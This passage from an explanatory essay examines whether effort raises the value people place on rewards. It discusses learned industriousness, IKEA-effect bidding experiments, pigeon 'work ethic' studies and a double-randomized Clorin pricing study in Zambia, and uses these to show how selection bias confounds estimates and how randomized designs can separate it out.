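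Practice can make a task less tiring, but it probably did not in Clay and colleagues' experiments, because people practiced on a different task and the groups were equally accurate at each level of difficulty. The training might also have made people care more about succeeding. In the laboratory, the experimental group reported higher achievement motivation (3.18 versus 2.90 on a 4-point scale), but the two online experiments that measured this found no difference.

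Records of past rewards also rarely go back far enough. *Breaking Procrastination Down* (2026) found that feedback made effort feel more rewarding, although people didn't report working harder. The researchers think the feedback revived associations between effort and reward from earlier in life. If so, people already differ in v when an experiment begins. Outside experiments, people who enjoy effort may seek out demanding work that rewards it, so their history of rewards may partly depend on their tastes.

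The model may need more than one v per person. Eisenberger describes an experiment in which students compared drawings for two people, one of whom demanded more from them. The students later wrote longer and better essays when the more demanding person set the essay. In another experiment, children who had earned points for reading accurately later drew more accurately, while those who had earned points for reading fast made up stories faster. The model would need to account for which kind of effort earned the reward, and in what setting.

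The simple rule also predicts that v will fall from 1.3 to about 0.4 after five unpaid hard tasks. Clay and colleagues found no such decline over 50 unpaid sums, and the difference between the groups online, if anything, grew. Either people unlearn the value of effort much more slowly than they learn it, or the rule is wrong.

### Did people still expect to be paid?

Participants may have chosen harder sums because they still expected to be paid for effort. Suppose Ana doesn't enjoy effort but thinks there is a 20% chance that the hard sum will earn her 10 units. This adds 2 units to its expected value, so she chooses it 73% of the time, the same rate as if she enjoyed effort. If someone convinced her that no money was coming, her rate would fall to 27%, whereas it would stay at 73% if she enjoyed effort.

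Clay and colleagues had told people that the sums were unpaid, and they excluded one laboratory participant who expected money anyway. These steps address expectations that people are aware of and willing to report. Clay and colleagues accept that effort may also have become an unconscious signal of reward, or that people may have formed a short-lived habit of choosing difficult tasks. The lack of a decline over 50 sums is evidence against people expecting immediate payment, but not against them expecting money at the end.

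Learned industriousness may even involve an expectation of reward. *Training Willpower* (2022) describes the theory as saying that if hard tasks consistently bring larger rewards, feeling effort makes one expect a large reward. The psychologist Howard Rachlin suggested to Eisenberger that animals might simply learn a rule that rewards require sustained activity. Eisenberger replied that rats also ran more after learning to press a lever harder, even when they had not needed more presses or more time. But a broader rule, that effort brings rewards, would explain this too. *Training Willpower* presents the theory as treating effort as a secondary reinforcer, but a choice between two sums can't show whether effort has become one or the person has learned such a rule.

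A third group that learned the same payment rule without doing the work could test whether doing the work matters. Its members would watch a computer do the memory blocks and receive the same payments as the experimental group, with more for harder blocks. Everyone would then choose among the unpaid sums, and afterwards say how likely they had thought each level was to pay. If the watchers chose sums as hard as the experimental group did, an expectation of payment or a learned link between difficulty and money would be enough to explain the result. If the watchers had the same expectations but chose easier sums, the difference would have to come from the experimental group having done the rewarded work.

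## Assigning effort at random after people have chosen

People who have worked hard for something usually value it highly afterwards. They may have worked because they already wanted it, or the work may have made them want it more. The infants who watched the circle jump couldn't tell these explanations apart, and neither can anyone watching people choose how hard to work. Researchers can find out how much value the work adds by deciding at random who does it. If they let people choose first, they can also measure how much the keener people differed from the others at the start.

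### Why keen people distort the comparison

Suppose the value someone later places on an outcome is

V = v + mE

Here v is the person's original goal value, before any work, E is the amount of effort, and m is the value that each unit of effort adds. A researcher who compares people who chose their own effort, and draws the best straight line through the results, will find a slope of

m + Cov(v, E) / Var(E)

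The second term is selection bias. It is positive when people with higher original values also work more. If a coin flip decides who works, v and E are unrelated on average, so the second term disappears and the slope is m.

Suppose two people value the café's coffee at 10 and 4. Only the one who values it at 10 walks there, so E is 1 for her and 0 for him. The walk adds 2 to her value, so she now values the coffee at 12 while he still values it at 4. The walk caused only 2 of this gap of 8, and the other 6 existed before she set out. In the formula, the covariance is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the bias is 6. If a coin flip decided who walked in a large group of such people, the walkers would value the coffee at 9 on average and the others at 7.

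An observer who treats effort only as a cost would attribute the whole gap of 8 to a difference in original tastes. Someone who attributed it all to the work would overestimate the work's effect fourfold.

The bias can also be negative. Someone who loves a desk may pay extra to have it delivered assembled, while someone who barely cares buys the cheap flat-pack version. If the first person values the desk at 10 and the second at 4, and assembling it adds 2, the person who did the work ends up valuing it at 6, which is 4 less than the person who didn't.

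Even when an experiment assigns effort, the bias returns if researchers analyze how much effort people say they made. In *The Effect of Perceived Effort on Reward Valuation*, assigning people to a harder task had no significant effect on a brain signal that responds to rewards, but within the high-effort group, people who reported more effort had a stronger signal. Effort may have made the reward more valuable to them, but people who cared more about the reward may also have tried harder. The lack of a significant effect from assigned effort isn't strong evidence that effort doesn't change a reward's value, because people found the harder task only modestly more difficult (4.56 versus 3.70 on average).

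### Initiations, storage boxes and Lego

Effort justification is people's tendency to raise their opinion of a thing so that their work for it seems worthwhile. *The IKEA Effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2012) describes the classic experiment, by Aronson and Mills (1959). Women went through a severe initiation, a mild one or none before joining a discussion group, and those given the severe one liked the group more. Gerard and Mathewson published a replication in 1966. But an initiation can be severe without being hard work, so the result may reflect unpleasantness more than effort.

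In their first experiment, Norton and colleagues randomly assigned some students to assemble a plain black IKEA storage box and others to inspect one that was already assembled. Each student then bid the most they would pay for the box, and the researchers drew a price at random. Students who had bid at least that much bought the box at that price. Because a bid affected whether students bought the box but not what they paid, they had no reason to bid less than the box was worth to them.

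| Product | Participants | Average bid by builders for their own product | Average bid in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage box | 52 | $0.78 | $0.48 by people given an assembled box |
| Origami frog or crane | 106 | $0.23 | $0.05 by other people for the same origami |
| Lego set | 118 | $0.84 | $0.32 by people given an assembled set |
| Storage box | 39 | $1.46 | $0.59 by people who had to stop two steps early |

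Builders in the first experiment bid 63% more than the others. An observer who used their bids to estimate what the box was worth to them before they built it would overestimate by about 30 cents. That figure is uncertain, since the reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 58 cents. It may also not apply elsewhere, since builders in the last experiment bid 68 cents more for the same kind of box than builders in the first, which is more than twice the 30-cent effect of building.

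The origami makers valued their own work almost as highly as other people valued origami by experts, for which they bid 27 cents. The makers didn't seem to be paying extra just to avoid losing something they had made. When 14 more students folded cranes, they bid 19 cents on average and expected other students to bid 21.

In the Lego experiment, pairs of people bid on both their own set and their partner's, and the higher bidder for each set bought it. Building raised bids for people's own sets by 52 cents, but it also raised bids for their partners' sets by 16 cents, from 26 to 42. Part of the increase in bids for their own sets may have come from a brief renewed interest in Lego rather than attachment to their own work.

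A third group built their sets and then took them apart. They had done more work than the builders, but bid only 43 cents for their own sets and 29 cents for their partners', a difference that was not significant. Norton and colleagues conclude that effort raises value only when it leads to a finished product. A formula that fits this better is

V = v + mES

where S is 1 if the work succeeds and its product survives, and 0 if not. If people finish only half the time, random assignment will show an average effect of half of m.

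Leaving out the people who fail to finish would bring back selection bias. Suppose half of those assigned to build value the product at 10 and half at 4, only those who value it at 10 finish, and finishing adds 2. The finishers' average is then 12, while the average in a comparison group not assigned to build is 7. Of the gap of 5, finishing accounts for 2 and dropping the people who value the product less accounts for 3.

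The results also don't show that effort is what matters about building. Builders learn how a box fits together, handle it for longer and can feel proud of it. Norton and colleagues point out that people who took their Lego apart handled it for even longer, which counts against handling as the explanation. Pride in the finished product could still explain the results, as could a feeling of ownership. In research with children, how much they valued their own creations did not depend on how much effort they put in. To measure the effect of effort, researchers would need to have everyone finish the same product and randomly vary how hard it was to make.

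### Pigeons that had worked for a color

Pigeons are unlikely to feel a need to justify their work, so if effort makes a reward more attractive to them too, there must be a simpler explanation. Clement, Feltus and colleagues (2000), in *"Work Ethic" in Pigeons*, trained eight pigeons to peck at a white circle. On half of the trials, one peck replaced the circle with two colors, and choosing the right one earned food. On the other half, it took 20 pecks to bring up a different pair of colors, and the right choice earned the same food. They varied which colors followed which number of pecks, so a preference for red or green couldn't explain the results.

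They then let the pigeons choose between the two colors that had led to food. In 69% of these choices, the pigeons picked the color that had followed 20 pecks. Between the two colors that had never led to food, they picked the one from the 20-peck trials 84% of the time. The number of pecks at the start of a test (none, one or 20) made no significant difference.

Clement and colleagues attribute this to contrast. Twenty pecks leave a pigeon in a worse state than one peck, so a signal that food is coming is a bigger improvement after twenty. Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, reports that pigeons also preferred signals that had followed a delay or the absence of food, which suggests that any unpleasant experience may have this effect. Children and adults behaved similarly when they clicked a mouse instead of pecking, and most of the adults couldn't say why they had made their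 choice.

In a related experiment, *Pigeons shift their preference toward locations of food that take more effort* found that pigeons' initial preference for one of two feeders weakened after that feeder required one peck and the other required 30. Their preference did not weaken similarly when both feeders gave food regardless of effort.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the original result. One group ran five experiments closely modeled on it, and the pigeons' preference between the two rewarded colors didn't differ significantly from chance in any of them. In another group's study, pigeons chose the colors from the 20-peck trials 75% of the time when the test began with one peck, but only 34% of the time when it began with 20. These birds may have been choosing whichever color they didn't associate with the number of pecks they had just made, in which case the test doesn't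 measure value.

Zentall and a colleague replied that the effect may need 30 or more extra training sessions, although the original pigeons had only 20. Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behavior analysts, describes a 2009 paper as another failure to find the effect. The pigeon result is weak support for the idea that effort raises value in animals generally, because the original experiment used only eight birds and several later studies failed to find the effect.

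Contrast would still be important if it occurs in people, because it links the two benefits of effort that a cost-only model leaves out. If an outcome gains value only as a relief from unpleasant work, the gain should depend on the net effort function, N:

V = v + k·N(E)

where k is the strength of the contrast. Someone who dislikes a climb, with an N of 4 and a k of 0.5, would value the mug at the end 2 units more. Someone who enjoys it, with an N of −4, would value the mug 2 units less than if it had come free. Pride in finishing predicts no such reversal. Researchers could test this by measuring how much people like the work before assigning it.

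### A price to agree to and a price to pay

Economists face the same selection problem with money. Households that pay more for a health product often use it more. The higher price may have put off people who didn't really want it, which economists call a screening effect. Or people may use the product so that their money doesn't seem wasted, which is a sunk-cost effect. Randomly varying the price isn't enough to separate the two effects, because a higher price changes both who buys and how much they have paid.

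Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2007), in *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?*, solved this by randomizing the price twice. Their marketers went door to door in Lusaka, Zambia, and offered about 1,000 households a bottle of Clorin, a chlorine solution for purifying drinking water, at a randomly chosen price between 300 and 800 kwacha (800 kwacha was about 25 US cents). People who agreed to buy then opened a sealed envelope containing a random discount they hadn't known about. The bottle was free for 40% of them, and the rest paid at least 100 kwacha less than they had agreed to. About two weeks later, the researchers asked whether the household's water contained Clorin and tested it for chlorine.

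If two households both agreed to pay 700 kwacha, but one ends up paying 600 and the other nothing, a difference in use must come from the payment, because both were willing to pay the same price. If two households both pay 200, but one had agreed to 300 and the other to 700, a difference in use must come from differences between households that agree to each price.

To explain how a payment could affect use, Ashraf and colleagues assume that people regret buying something they don't use. A household then puts Clorin in its water if

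v + ε ≥ −ρp

where v is the benefit the household expected when it bought the bottle, after subtracting the trouble of using it, and ε is any later change in that benefit. The price actually paid is p, and ρ is the strength of regret. If ρ is 0.1, a household that paid 600 kwacha will use the Clorin even when using it is a nuisance equivalent to losing up to 60 kwacha. A household that got it free will use it only if doing so is worthwhile.

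The experiment produced clear evidence of screening. Nearly 80% of households agreed to buy at 300 kwacha, compared with about 50% at 800. Among buyers who ended up paying the same amount, each extra 100 kwacha in the offered price raised the share using Clorin by 3 to 4 percentage points. Adjusting for characteristics such as wealth and education reduced this effect by only about 10%. So researchers who study freely chosen effort can't assume that adjusting for such characteristics will remove selection bias.

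The price people actually paid had no consistent effect. The 95% confidence intervals ruled out increases of more than 3.6 percentage points in reported use, or 1.9 points in chlorine tests, for each additional 100 kwacha paid. But the difference between the screening and sunk-cost effects was not statistically significant (p = 0.233 for reported use and 0.072 for the tests). The estimates also left open whether paying something for Clorin makes people use it more than getting it free.

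Answers to hypothetical questions predicted behavior poorly. More than 20% of people said they would be more likely to finish a juice they disliked if it had cost more, but these people showed no clear sign of using Clorin more when they had paid more for it.

The results might differ for larger sums. Ashraf and colleagues mention a later study that used a version of their design with mosquito nets and reached somewhat different conclusions. Finding no sunk-cost effect here doesn't contradict the results with storage boxes, because paying 600 kwacha doesn't make people feel skilled the way working can.

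### Stairs to agree to and stairs to climb

The same design could work with effort. It would have an advantage over simply assigning tasks, because people may react differently to work they chose. According to self-perception theory, which Inzlicht and colleagues include in their review, people infer from their own hard work that they must like what they worked for. They reason about themselves as the neighbour reasons about the woman who walks to the café. Someone who knows that a coin flip determined her workload has no reason to draw this conclusion, so an experiment that gave her no choice could miss the effect.

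Suppose researchers offer people a mug for climbing stairs and randomly set the number of stairs at 100 or 200. Those who agree open an envelope containing the number they must actually climb, which is never more than they agreed to. After the climb, they choose between the mug and various sums of cash, and the researchers carry out one of those choices at random. People in this design would climb different numbers of stairs, whereas Marcowski and colleagues varied only the number people read about.

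For example, suppose that equal numbers of people originally value the mug at 5, 8 and 11. Every 100 stairs has a net cost of 3 and later adds 1 to the mug's value, which nobody foresees. Everyone agrees to climb 100 stairs. Only people who value the mug at 8 or 11 agree to climb 200, because that has a net cost of 6.

| Stairs agreed to | Stairs climbed | Average original value | Average later value |
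|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 8 | 9 |
| 200 | 200 | 9.5 | 11.5 |
| 200 | 100 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| 200 | 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

If nobody's workload changed, the researchers would see only the first two rows and might conclude that 100 extra stairs add 2.5 to the mug's value. Among people who agreed to 200 stairs, those who climb 200 value the mug 1 more than those who climb 100, which is the true effect of the extra stairs. Among people who climb 100, those who had agreed to 200 value the mug 1.5 more than those who had agreed to 100, because the people who wanted it least turned down the longer climb.

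The last row could also expose a cost-only observer's mistake. Suppose the net cost of 6 for 200 stairs is a strain of 10 minus an enjoyment of 4. An observer who knows only about the strain will conclude that everyone who agreed to the climb values the mug at 10 or more. But half of those who are then excused from climbing will accept 9 in cash instead of the mug.

Reducing the workload is safer than increasing it. If the researchers told people who had agreed to climb 100 stairs to climb 200 instead, those who valued the mug at 5 would quit. The people who stayed would value it at 11.5 on average, compared with 9 among those who climbed only 100, so the misleading difference of 2.5 would return.

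Reductions have a drawback too, because people may like the mug more out of relief or gratitude. If every 100 stairs they are spared adds d to the mug's value, then

V = v + mF + d(A − F) = v + dA + (m − d)F

where A is the number of stairs agreed to and F the number climbed, both in hundreds. Comparing people who agreed to the same climb now gives m − d. With an m of 1 and a d of 0.4, the researchers would estimate the effect of effort at 0.6 and attribute too much to selection. Ashraf and colleagues note the same problem with the size of their discounts, which their data can't separate from the two prices.

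The researchers could reduce surprise by telling everyone in advance that a draw will set the workload at 0, 100 or 200 stairs. All participants would then have agreed to the same terms, though those who drew 200 might still feel unlucky. The researchers should also tell everyone what the mug costs in a shop, as the marketers in Lusaka did with Clorin, so that people don't take a long climb as a sign of a better mug.

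### Pleasure, foresight and individual differences

The value a climb adds to the mug doesn't show how people felt during the climb. Two people might both value the mug at 8 before climbing 200 stairs and at 10 afterwards, even if one loved the climb and the other hated it. We can learn only about N from which climbs each person agrees to, as with the typists' piece rates.

Enjoyment could also affect the estimate of m. Someone who had fun building a box might pay extra for it as a souvenir, which is one reason to use a dull product, as Norton and colleagues did. *Effort paradox redux* (Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders, 2025) raises the related possibility that people mistake good feelings about an outcome for value in the effort itself. Assigning effort at random doesn't rule this out if finishing a harder task also feels like a bigger success, so researchers would have to vary success separately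 from effort.

We also can't tell from the size of m whether people foresee it. If the people in the stair example knew that climbing 200 stairs would add 2 to the mug's value, even those who originally valued it at 5 would agree to the climb, because 7 is more than the net cost of 6, so everyone would agree. But everyone would also agree if nobody foresaw the increase and the climb had a net cost of only 4. An observer who wrongly assumes that people don't foresee the increase will overestimate some of their original values, as with the woman who expected the walk to improve her coffee.

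*Work More, Then Feel More* provides some evidence about what people expect. People assigned to put more effort into writing an advertising slogan thought they would be happier if it won a contest (6.28 versus 4.76 on average). But they made this prediction after doing the work, so it doesn't show that they would have foreseen the difference when deciding whether to start. A better test would be to ask people, before they agree to a climb, how much they would value the mug afterwards, and compare their answers with how much people who have done the climb value it.

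We also can't learn much about any one person from an average effect. Suppose half of the people who do no work value a product at 4 and half at 10, while half of those who do the work value it at 6 and half at 12. The work may have added 2 for everyone, or it may have added 8 for the people who started at 4 and taken away 4 from those who started at 10. A randomized experiment of any size can't distinguish these explanations, because it measures each person's valuation either with the work or without it, never both.

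The spread of values can sometimes suggest how the effect of effort varies between people. In Norton and colleagues' first experiment, the standard deviation of bids was 40 cents among people who received an assembled box and 63 cents among those who built one. Adding the same 30 cents to everyone's value would have left the spread at about 40 cents, while multiplying everyone's value by 1.6 would have increased it to about 65 cents. The result therefore fits an effect that is larger for people who already value the box more, but with only 52 participants the difference in spread is uncertain, and other patterns of individual effects could produce it.

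Researchers could learn more about individuals by having each person earn many similar products with randomly assigned workloads, much as every pigeon learned about both one peck and 20. They would have to assume that the work for one product didn't change the value of the next. Also, someone who already has nine mugs may not want a tenth, regardless of how many stairs they climbed to earn it.
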